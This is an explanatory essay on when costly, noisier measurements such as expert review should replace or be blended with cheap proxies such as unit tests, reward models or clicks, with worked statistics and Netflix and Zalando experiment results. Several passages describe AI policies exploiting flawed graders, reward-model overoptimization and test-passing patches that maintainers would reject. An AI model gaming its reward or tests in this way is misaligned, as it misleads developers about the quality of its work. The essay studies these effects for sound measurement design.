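# When a noisy but more valid measurement should replace, or join, a cheap proxy in AI objectives

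## The choice between a cheap proxy and a costly, noisier measurement

Developers improve AI systems by scoring their outputs and favouring whatever scores well. The score usually comes from something cheap enough to apply to every output, such as an automated test, a rating by another model or a count of clicks, and it rarely measures quality directly. A more faithful measurement is often available, such as an expert's review of the output or a check on how users fare several months later. But it takes far more money or time, and repeated measurements of the same output may disagree. The developer can keep the cheap score, replace it with the faithful one, or combine the two. The best choice depends on the size and kind of errors in each, the money or time needed for another faithful measurement, and how hard training pushes the system towards a high score.

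Suppose a coding assistant writes patches, which are small changes to an existing program. Its developer can run unit tests on every patch. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of the code and checks its output against the expected output. It costs almost nothing to run and normally gives the same result every time. The developer can also pay experienced engineers to read patches and say whether they would accept them, but the engineers will get through only a small fraction and will not always agree.

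*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared these two signals. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed patch to a project.) The patches were written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, where an automated grader scores patches by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Taking that 68% as the ceiling, the automated grader's scores were about 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate, and maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the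 tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's standards, but others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the issue.

The 24-point gap suggests that the tests miss much of what maintainers care about. The 68% figure suggests that a single maintainer's verdict is unreliable, though some of those rejections may be due to the artificial setting, which used old issues and lacked the usual automatic checks. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about the remaining 10%. The AI patches came from 2024 and 2025 models that had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what such systems can do.

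### Terms

The target is what the designer wants more of, which here is patches that solve the problem without causing the project trouble later. No available signal measures it perfectly. A proxy is a cheap signal that is related to the target and used in its place. Unit tests are a proxy, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) calls them "inherently incomplete" as a reward for code. A costly measurement is closer in meaning to the target than the proxy is, but it is more expensive and often noisier per reading. Maintainer review is a costly measurement rather than the target itself, because maintainers make mistakes and their standards may change as AI systems write more of the code they see.

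Reliability is how closely repeated readings of the same thing agree. Validity is how closely a signal would track the target if averaging removed all its random error, the part that varies between readings. A signal can be high in one and low in the other. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark above, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests failed working solutions because they required implementation details missing from the instructions. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. Averaging repeated runs of such a test doesn't correct the error, because each run gives the same wrong verdict.

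A blend is a weighted combination of the proxy and the costly measurement. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes outputs, models or behaviour towards a high score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use a simple form of this pressure, in which only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold are kept. Raising the threshold increases the pressure. Goodhart's law is the observation that enough pressure on a proxy tends to break its link with the goal.

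### Validity, noise and price

People who call expert review "better" than unit tests usually mean that it is more valid. It is also more expensive and noisier, though a more valid measurement need not be either. Even specialists can disagree considerably. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), expert annotators sorted code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

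In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of finished work from their own occupation without knowing who had produced them (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader, which was faster and cheaper, agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

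The grader saves most of the cost for five points less agreement, but agreement with individual experts mixes the grader's errors with the experts' own. A grader that errs at random and one that steadily favours a certain layout could both score 66%, yet training against them would have very different effects. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their grader a full substitute and still recommend human comparison. They dealt with the experts' noise by collecting more comparisons, with three outputs per model on each of 220 tasks and three experts judging each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly two thousand hours of expert time.

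The cost of expert review also limits how well anyone can check whether a measurement is valid. To audit SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, which meant over 1,400 reviews just to check the tests.

### Keep, switch or blend

There are good reasons to keep a cheap proxy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, gives the usual ones: a reward from such a checker takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and seemed to many researchers difficult to game. Anyone can also rerun it on a new system as soon as that system appears. If a developer can afford only one expert reading per candidate, noise in the readings may hide the real differences between candidates, in which case a slightly biased score that is always available will pick the better one more often. Cheap proxies can also be improved.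 When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29% because the old tests had passed incorrect programs. Fixing this did not require paying a reviewer for every new output.

The opposite policy is to switch to the valid signal as soon as one exists. Its defenders can point out that paying for more reviewers reduces random error, since ten give a steadier average than one, whereas rerunning tests will never reveal that a patch is unreadable. In an earlier and smaller comparison on 18 real tasks, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was not easily usable as it stood, because of thin test coverage, bad formatting or poor general quality. A developer who rewards only passing tests gives the assistant no incentive to fix these problems.

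Both policies ignore something the developer knows. The first throws away the expert readings and the second throws away the tests, although each says something about the target. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, treats the same dilemma at Netflix, where analysts run randomised experiments on product changes and must decide which changes to launch. The "north star" is the outcome the company cares about, and the proxy is a quicker signal. Chou scores each change by

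*a* × (estimated effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (estimated effect on the north star),

with *a* between 0 and 1. The best *a* falls as experiments grow, because a larger experiment measures the north star more precisely, and it rises with the quality of the proxy.

In one Netflix experimentation programme, with 15 past experiments, the proxy was clicks and the north star metric was plays. Clicks were about six times more sensitive to product changes. At the median experiment size, about 5 million per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. At 25 million per group it put about 90% on plays, and below roughly 2 million it put no weight on them. Deciding by clicks alone gave higher expected returns than deciding by plays alone at every size Netflix had used, so replacing clicks with plays entirely would have been a mistake there.

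The blend beat both single metrics at all these sizes. This is unsurprising, because setting *a* to 1 or 0 gives the two single-metric policies, so the best blend cannot do worse than either by the standard used to choose its weights. The hard part is estimating the weights. Chou could do so because Netflix had a record of experiments with both metrics. A developer who has never had reviewers and tests score the same patches would have to guess.

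### Four uses of a signal

Chou's experiments measured finished product changes, whereas a model in training changes in response to its scores. The model being trained is called the policy. It produces several outputs for a prompt, and each output is scored. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. The scores may come from a reward model, which has learned to score outputs from human judgments, typically pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred. They may also come from a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong, for instance by running unit tests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and for that reason developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the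 policy moves away from its starting point. Best-of-*n* is a simpler method that draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters.

When a developer uses a signal to estimate how good a system is, the estimate averages over many outputs, so random errors largely cancel but a consistent leniency remains in full. This is why METR could measure its gap with a standard error of 2.7 points even though single verdicts were unreliable. That figure leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which rests on only 47 patches.

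When choosing among finished candidates, only the order of the scores matters, so a test suite that inflates every patch's score equally does not affect the choice. But each candidate needs its own score, so a noisy reviewer's errors can't be averaged out across outputs.

Training usually requires too many scores for experts to provide them all. The policy also adapts to the scores, including any flaws in them.

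Lastly, a developer may want to check a trained system. A check needs few measurements and can tolerate some noise, but it should be valid and independent of the training signal. Once a policy has learned to score well with a particular grader, a high score from that grader is weak evidence of anything else. The developer therefore can't simply count expert hours used for the reward toward the check as well.

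Experiments show that a signal can suit one of these uses and not another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of their accuracy and then used each to pick the best of 16 outputs. Benchmark accuracy correlated 0.87 with the quality of the picks. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, accuracy was only a rough guide. The reward models with at least decent scores gave similar results, except that some of the top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy did. For mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that verifiers built from language models judged fixed sets of answers more accurately than rule-based ones but were easier for a policy to exploit during training.

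In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model which orders every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n*, but can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. In their experiments, a proxy did better than the "true" reward for the first couple of passes through the data, but with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. These experiments were simulations, with a high-quality reward model standing in for human preferences as the true reward, though the point does not depend on that detail. Shang and colleagues similarly hold that how well a proxy works depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the proxy's distance from the target.

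### A running example

A small numerical model makes the choice concrete. Let *V* be the true quality of a patch, on a scale where patches have mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is

*P* = *V* + *S*, where *S* has mean 0 and variance 0.5.

The error *S* belongs to the patch. Running the tests again returns the same *P*, so repetition does not remove it. One expert reading is

*Y* = *V* + *e*, where *e* has mean 0 and variance 2.

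Each reviewer's reading of *Y* has its own error *e*. All the errors are independent of *V* and of one another, so the average of *k* readings has error variance 2/*k*. A blend gives weight *w* to *P* and 1 − *w* to that average, so *w* = 1 uses only the tests and *w* = 0 uses only the experts. The tests cost practically nothing per patch, while each reading of *Y* costs the same fixed amount.

This model treats the proxy as perfectly reliable but imperfectly valid, and the expert reading as perfectly valid but imperfectly reliable. It overstates the experts' validity, since real reviewers share tastes and blind spots that averaging would not remove. It also favors the proxy by assuming that *S* is unrelated to true quality and that nobody is trying to make it large. These assumptions are reasonable for a batch of finished patches but may stop being true once a policy trains on *P*.

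## Telling random error from systematic error

The running example gives each signal a single kind of error. Most real signals have both kinds, in proportions that the developer does not know. A general model of one reading of a patch is

reading = *V* + *B* + *e*,

where *V* is the target, *B* is systematic error and *e* is random error. If all the reviewers on a project dislike long functions, each of them will mark down a good patch that contains one, and that shared penalty is part of *B*. A reviewer who skims the patch adds to *e*. For the unit tests, *B* is the *S* of the running example and *e* is zero.

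Suppose the developer averages *k* readings of the same patch. The random errors are independent, so their sum has *k* times the variance of one error. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves 1/*k* of the original. *B* is the same in every reading, so the average contains all of it. The error variance of the average is therefore

Var(*B*) + Var(*e*)/*k*.

Averaging ten expert readings reduces a random variance of 2 to 0.2. If the experts' shared tastes add a systematic variance of 0.25, the total is 0.45, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 0.25.

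### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error makes two related things look less related than they are, an effect called attenuation. Let *X* = *T* + *e*, where *T* = *V* + *B* is the part of a reading that repeats, and let *Z* be any other variable unrelated to *e*. The noise leaves the covariance alone, so Cov(*X*, *Z*) = Cov(*T*, *Z*), but it raises the variance of *X* from Var(*T*) to Var(*T*) + Var(*e*). Hence

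corr(*X*, *Z*) = corr(*T*, *Z*) × √*r*, with *r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)).

The ratio *r* is the reliability of *X*, which equals the correlation between two independent readings of the same things. If *Z* is noisy too, the observed correlation is also multiplied by the square root of *Z*'s reliability. Charles Spearman's classical correction, published in 1904, reverses this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

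In the running example, *P* and one expert reading *Y* have covariance 1 and variances 1.5 and 3, so their correlation is 1/√4.5, or 0.471. Random error in the expert readings lowers this figure, so a developer could wrongly conclude from it that the tests are poor. Two experts who read the same patches correlate at only 1/3, while the tests repeat perfectly. Dividing 0.471 by √(1/3) corrects for the experts' error and gives 0.816, which is exactly the correlation between *P* and true quality.

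The correction works here because the experts have no systematic error. In general, it recovers the correlation with *T*, the experts' long-run consensus, which may differ from *V*. Suppose the experts share a taste with variance 0.25. If that taste is unrelated to the tests' errors, the corrected figure falls to 0.730, which is too low. If the tests' error *S* includes the same taste, the figure rises to 0.913, which is too high. These cases can't be distinguished from the readings alone.

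### The switching point for a single signal

If the developer may use only one signal, the natural choice is the one that correlates better with *V*. For the tests,

corr(*V*, *P*) = 1/√1.5 = 0.816,

and for the average of *k* expert readings,

corr(*V*, average of *Y*) = 1/√(1 + 2/*k*).

| Expert readings averaged | Correlation with *V*, no shared taste | Correlation with *V*, shared taste of variance 0.25 |
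|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.816 | 0.756 |
| 8 | 0.894 | 0.816 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.894 |

If the experts have no shared taste, they match the tests at four readings, where their remaining random variance, 2/*k*, equals the tests' systematic variance of 0.5. They are better from the fifth reading on. With a shared taste of variance 0.25, they need eight readings to match the tests. If the experts' systematic variance were 0.5 or more, they would never be better than the tests, however many the developer hired.

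If quality and errors are normally distributed, a score whose correlation with the target is ρ orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The tests therefore order about 80% of pairs correctly, one expert about 70%, and ten experts about 87%.

### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

The same trade-off arises when companies test product changes. In a randomised experiment, or A/B test, some users get a change and others do not, and the difference between the groups estimates the change's effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome. They show that this equals

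latent correlation / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance).

The latent correlation is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the two metrics. The signal variance is how much the proxy's true effect varies across experiments, and the noise variance is the variance of the error in estimating that effect within one experiment. Both signals in the running example fit the formula. The tests have a latent correlation of 0.816 and no noise, while the experts have a latent correlation of 1 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 2/*k*.

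Adding users to an experiment works like adding reviewers to a patch. It reduces the noise variance in inverse proportion to the number of users but doesn't change the latent correlation between the metric and the outcome. A small experiment therefore needs a steady metric, even if it is only loosely related to the outcome, while a large one can use a noisier metric that follows the outcome more closely. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

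To apply the formula, Tripuraneni and colleagues need the covariance of true effects, which nobody observes. They estimate it with a two-level hierarchical model. At the upper level, each experiment's true effects on all the metrics are drawn from one joint normal distribution. At the lower level, the estimated effects equal the true effects plus normal error, whose covariance analysts can calculate from that experiment's user data. The covariance of the estimates across experiments is therefore the sum of the known error covariance and the unknown covariance of true effects, and fitting the model to many past experiments estimates the unknown part. This assumes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the past ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

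They tried the method on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, with sizes from roughly a million to a hundred million. The method combined three metrics that experts had picked by hand, using weights that changed with the size of each experiment. They fitted the model on three-quarters of the tests at a time and evaluated it on the rest. To calculate one measure, the proxy score, they took the number of tests where the proxy and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracted the number where both moved significantly in opposite directions, and divided the result by the number where the long-term outcome moved significantly.

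The size-dependent combination scored 0.666. An older method with fixed weights scored 0.611, even though its weights were chosen to maximise this score. One of the single metrics also scored 0.611, but it showed a significant effect in only 6% of tests, compared with 18% for the combination. The most sensitive metric showed a significant effect in 37% of tests but scored only 0.222.

These results support adapting the proxy to the experiment, though the gain over fixed weights is modest and is reported without confidence intervals. The winning combination had an estimated proxy quality of 0.302, so even the best proxy built from these metrics was only weakly correlated with the true long-term effect in a typical test.

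### Estimating the errors when nobody sees the target

The simplest way to estimate random error is to repeat the ratings. If two reviewers rate each patch, half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates the random variance, which is 2 in the running example. The covariance between their ratings estimates the variance of whatever the two ratings share, which is 1 in the example.

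The unit tests' systematic error can be detected only by comparing their scores with a different signal that does not share it. The tests' scores have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 1 with the expert readings. If the two signals are on the same scale and the experts have no systematic error of their own, the remaining 0.5 of the variance must be error in the tests.

In product experiments, analysts can get repeated readings by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and estimating the effects separately in each. The errors in the two halves are independent because they come from different people. Analysts can then estimate the true covariance, with no noise to subtract, by taking the covariance across experiments between the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. However, each effect estimate uses only half the data. Bibaut, Chou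 and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe a version that leaves out one user at a time and so uses almost all the data, but it needs heavy computation on data from every user.

Their less demanding alternative uses only summary figures from past experiments. On average, the covariance of the estimated effects equals the covariance of the true effects plus a noise term that shrinks as the number of users per experiment grows. Running more experiments of the same size does not shrink it, so an analyst with thousands of small experiments may get a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. But the analyst can subtract the noise term, which is easy to measure because it depends on how the metrics vary together across users. Chou's Netflix blend also needs separate estimates of the noise and the true effects.

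### Errors that two signals share

The noise term matters most when the proxy and the outcome share errors. People who click a lot may also buy a lot. If chance puts more of them in the group that gets a change, clicks and purchases will both be higher in that group even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, the effect on clicks then seems to predict the effect on purchases. Bibaut and colleagues point out that the true relation can even be negative, because clickbait headlines can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

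An artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how much correlated noise can distort the observed correlation between two metrics. The true effects correlate at 0.2, while the noise has twice their variance and correlates at 0.7, so the observed correlation is about 0.53. Spearman's correction makes the estimate worse because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. Each metric has a reliability of 1/3, so the correction gives an impossible correlation of 1.6. Subtracting the noise covariance before applying the correction recovers 0.2. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the example exaggerated, but in their real experiments the noise in many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

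Bibaut and colleagues studied a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 treatment-control comparisons at Netflix. The slope relating the treatment effects on the two metrics was about 50% larger when they cut every experiment down to one million users than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the median bias by about 63%. They measured that bias against a benchmark computed by applying the same correction to the full experiments, so the result mainly shows that the correction makes small experiments agree better with large ones.

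Patch reviews can have the same problem. If reviewers see the test results before giving a verdict, a patch that wrongly passes a test may get a higher score from both the tests and the reviewers, which will make the tests look more valid than they are.

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) argues that an analyst should not always remove shared error before choosing a proxy, using 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. The outcome was profit up to four weeks after the experiment, and its reliability was 0.104, so only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects was real. To explain the argument, Provenzano starts with two candidates whose true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8, and whose shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. The observed covariances are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8 that ranks the candidates correctly. Subtracting the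 shared error exactly shrinks the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so the analyst needs sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two candidates equally well.

In simulations matched to the Zalando data, a method that made no correction for shared error ordered 82% of candidate pairs correctly. Removing the shared error completely lowered this to 64%, while correcting only for the proxy's own noise raised it to 85%. With unlimited experiments, complete removal would order every pair correctly, and no correction would order 91% correctly. The result depends on better proxies also sharing more error with the outcome. That seemed to hold at Zalando, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and among those 14 alone there was too little evidence to rule out a correlation of zero. When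 Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%.

A developer should remove shared error when estimating how good a proxy is, for instance to set its weight in a blend, but may do better leaving some of it in when only ranking candidates from a small record.

The final comparison should use data that did not inform the decisions being compared. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) recommends cross-validation because noise amplifies the winner's curse, in which the candidate that looks best tends to have been partly lucky. At Zalando, judging decisions on the same customers whose data had informed them raised the uncorrected method's apparent reward from 0.249 to 0.562.

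### How label noise becomes systematic error

Random errors in labels can become systematic errors in a reward model. If five people compare the same two answers, their mistakes partly cancel. But a reward model is often trained on a single label per pair, and each wrong label shifts its parameters a little. After training, the model gives the same output the same score every time, so the effect of those mistakes on the score is fixed.

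Suppose, in the running example, that patches of the same type are equally good and that a reward model learns the quality of each type from four expert readings. The model's error has variance 2/4 = 0.5, the same as the average of four experts. But querying the model again does not reduce this error, and the model repeats it on every patch of that type, so it has become the same kind of error as *S*. The developer can reduce it only by collecting more labels and retraining.

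More labels help when labeling mistakes are unrelated to content. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, the better answer still wins three out of four comparisons, and a large enough dataset will recover the right order. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) considers the harder case in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the item. Where that chance is high, wrong labels dominate the training signal and the model fits them, and more labels from the same annotators would mostly repeat the mistake.

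Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested selecting outputs with such a model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They cite agreement rates of 60 to 75% between human annotators. To imitate this disagreement, they flipped 25% of the preference labels from a large "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data, and picked the answer with the highest average score from up to 12,500 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the picks eventually got worse by the gold model's standard if the labels had been flipped, but not if they were clean.

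The likely reason is that all five models had learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging cannot cancel an error they share. But using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, prevented the decline, which suggests that the models also had errors of their own that averaging five of them did not remove.

Checking a reward model against more data of the kind it learned from may not reveal its errors. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned from faulty and clean labels in a simulated feeding task. The reward learned from faulty labels was closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it in the situations that arose while a policy was training. Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers test more directly how far a policy exploits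 such errors.

### A good predictor that moves the wrong way

Even a perfect estimate of the correlation between proxy and target can mislead a developer, because it describes cases as they arise, not what will happen to the target when some action pushes the proxy up. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment raises the proxy and raising the proxy improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the proxy and the outcome have a strong positive correlation.

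The best-known case comes from cardiology. Among heart attack survivors, those with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether several drugs that suppress these beats also prevent deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered a first phase in which doctors adjusted the drugs. The trial then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to keep taking it or take a placebo. So the proxy, the frequency of extra beats, had already improved in every patient compared.

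After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, warns against assuming the same harm in other heart patients, since the trial enrolled a narrow, high-risk group.

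A simple equation, which follows the model that Bibaut and colleagues use for product changes, shows how this can happen:

effect on the outcome = *b* × (effect on the proxy) + direct effect.

The direct effect is everything the treatment does to the outcome without going through the proxy. If it is negative and large enough, the outcome gets worse even when the proxy improves. For example, a change to the coding assistant that raises *S* by 2 and lowers *V* by 1 will raise the test score by 1 while making the patches worse. We can't detect this from the correlation of 0.816, which was measured on earlier patches.

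A record of past experiments offers some protection because it includes the direct effects of the changes already tried. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that if effects are normally distributed around zero, choosing the proxy with the highest quality also minimises the chance that it gets the direction of an effect wrong. This holds only for new changes from the same population as the old ones. For a new kind of drug, or a new way of training a model, someone has to try it and measure the outcome itself, as the trial did by counting deaths.

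## Calculating how much weight each signal deserves

Once a developer has estimated the errors in each signal, choosing the weights is mostly arithmetic. In the running example the errors are independent, so a blend with weight *w* on the tests has error variance

0.5*w*² + (2/*k*)(1 − *w*)².

Raising *w* lets in more of the tests' error and less of the experts'. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel, at 0.5*w* = (2/*k*)(1 − *w*), which gives

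*w* = 4 / (4 + *k*).

This is precision weighting, which weights each signal in proportion to its precision (1 divided by its error variance). The tests have precision 2 and each expert reading adds 0.5, so the tests always count for as much as four expert readings.

The developer also knows that patches have mean quality 0 and variance 1, so a patch with a very high score has probably been lucky. That prior knowledge has precision 1 and pulls the estimate towards the mean:

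best estimate of *V* = (2*P* + (*k*/2) × average of *Y*) / (3 + *k*/2).

*Overcoming the winner's curse* uses the same normal-prior formula to shrink the estimated impact of product features launched after A/B tests. Shrinking can change the order of the patches if some have more readings than others, but not if all have the same number.

| Expert readings | Weight on tests | Weight on expert average | Correlation with *V*: tests alone | Experts alone | Blend |
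|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.894 |
| 40 | 0.087 | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The blend beats both signals each time, and it helps most when the two are about equally good. With four readings, it orders about 85% of random pairs correctly, compared with 80% for either signal alone. With one reading, the figure is 82%. With 40 readings, adding the tests raises the figure only from 93.0% to 93.3%.

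A badly weighted blend can be worse than a single signal. If the developer has one expert reading and averages it equally with the test score, the correlation with *V* drops to 0.784, below that of the tests alone. Any weight above 40% on that single reading makes the blend worse than the tests alone. An equal average beats both signals when *k* is between 2 and 11, but with 13 or more readings, the expert readings alone do better than the average.

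### Correlated errors and the condition for replacement

Precision weighting overcounts evidence when the signals make the same mistakes. The general rule is the one for linear regression:

weights = *C*⁻¹*g*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the signals and *g* lists each signal's covariance with the target. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* discounts whatever one signal merely repeats from another. Economists have long fitted such weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). A developer who never observes *V* has to build *C* and *g* from estimated error variances instead.

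For two signals on the same scale as *V*, the rule reduces to

- weight on the proxy ∝ error variance of the costly measurement − covariance of the two errors,
- weight on the costly measurement ∝ error variance of the proxy − covariance of the two errors.

So the proxy's weight is zero when the covariance of the errors equals the error variance of the costly measurement. That is the exact condition for replacing the proxy outright. In terms of correlations, and whatever the scales, it is

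corr(*P*, *V*) = corr(*P*, *Y*) × corr(*Y*, *V*),

which means that *P* is related to *V* only through *Y*. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the simplest case, in which one forecast is a copy of the other with extra noise added. The noisier copy contains no new information, so its best weight is zero.

If the errors are independent, the condition holds only if the costly measurement is perfect. So in the running example, the tests still get 4/(4 + *k*) of the weight, however many experts the developer hires.

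Suppose instead that the experts share a taste with variance 0.25, as in the earlier table of expert correlations. If the tests' errors are unrelated to that taste, the tests' share of the weight never falls below one third, and adding the tests to unlimited experts still raises the correlation with *V* from 0.894 to 0.926. But if half the variance of the tests' error comes from the same taste, the tests' share is 8/(8 + *k*), which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. Unlimited experts would then make the tests redundant, even though the experts are still wrong about some patches. The developer therefore needs to know how accurate the tests and the experts are, and whether they are wrong about the same patches.

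Weights can also be negative. Suppose experts slightly overrate long patches, with an error variance of 0.1, and the tests overrate the same patches twice as strongly. The tests' weight falls to zero at 20 expert readings and is negative beyond that. At 40 readings, the best blend is 1.2 times the expert average minus 0.2 times the test score. A patch that does better on the tests than with the experts is probably long, and the subtraction corrects for that. This blend is sound for estimating the quality of finished patches, but using it in training would reward the policy for failing tests.

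Correlated errors also reduce how much evidence a panel of judges provides. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes on a benchmark of paired answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.206, but the ten provided no more evidence than 3.5 independent judges would. If the engineers in the running example were replaced by ten judges with this correlation, each with error variance 2, a developer who treated the judges as independent would give the tests 29% of the weight. The tests should get 53%, provided that the judges' shared errors are unrelated to the tests' errors.

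Using different kinds of judges helped only to a limited extent because the shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher average correlation of 0.391 in another panel. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel slightly more accurate.

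### When estimated weights do worse than equal ones

All of this assumes that the developer knows the error variances and covariances. In practice they are estimates, and errors in them make the blend worse. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, give the cost as

extra error variance = variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the two signals.

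In the running example with one expert reading, the best blend lowers the error variance only from 0.5 to 0.4, and the difference between the signals has variance 2.5. If the estimated weight has a standard error above 0.2, the developer would therefore do better to use the tests alone. With four readings, the gain is larger and the signals differ less, so the weight can be off by much more before the blend does worse than the tests alone.

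Forecasters have run into this problem for decades. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights estimated to be optimal often predict worse than equal weights. One explanation it cites is that when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds noise for almost no benefit. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues reach a similar explanation in *The forecast combination puzzle* by treating the estimated weights as random.

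The problem is worst where negative weights appear. Radchenko and colleagues show that these arise when two signals are highly correlated and similar in variance, and that a small change in the estimates can then change the weights greatly. Setting negative weights to zero adds a small bias but makes the weights much steadier. Zero is an arbitrary cutoff, however, and the cutoff can be tuned instead. On a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, a tuned cutoff improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

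A developer with a few dozen patches scored on both signals should probably keep the weights between 0 and 1 and start near a simple average, unless one signal is clearly several times noisier than the other.

### Chou's weights for launch decisions

Chou's Netflix paper extends the regression rule to a decision with a significance test. The rule is to launch a product change if the blended estimate of its effect exceeds *z* times the standard error of that estimate. A *z* of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of launching a change that has no effect on either metric. Chou looks for the weights that maximise the expected gain in the north star from all launches, and finds that they are approximately proportional to

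(Σ_X + (1 + *z*²) 2Ω/*n*)⁻¹ Γ.

The symbols are:

- Σ_X, the covariance matrix of the *true* effects on the proxy and the north star across experiments.
- Ω, the covariance matrix of the two metrics across individual users.
- *n*, the number of users in each group. The errors in the estimated effects have covariance 2Ω/*n*, with a 2 because each estimate is the difference between two group averages.
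- *z*, the launch threshold.
- Γ, the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the north star.

The last step is to rescale the weights so they add up to 1. When *z* is zero, any positive estimate leads to a launch, and the formula is the regression rule with *C* = Σ_X + 2Ω/*n* and *g* = Γ. The approximation improves quickly as experiments grow. When noise makes up more than 1/*z*² of the variance of the blended estimate, Chou solves for the weights numerically.

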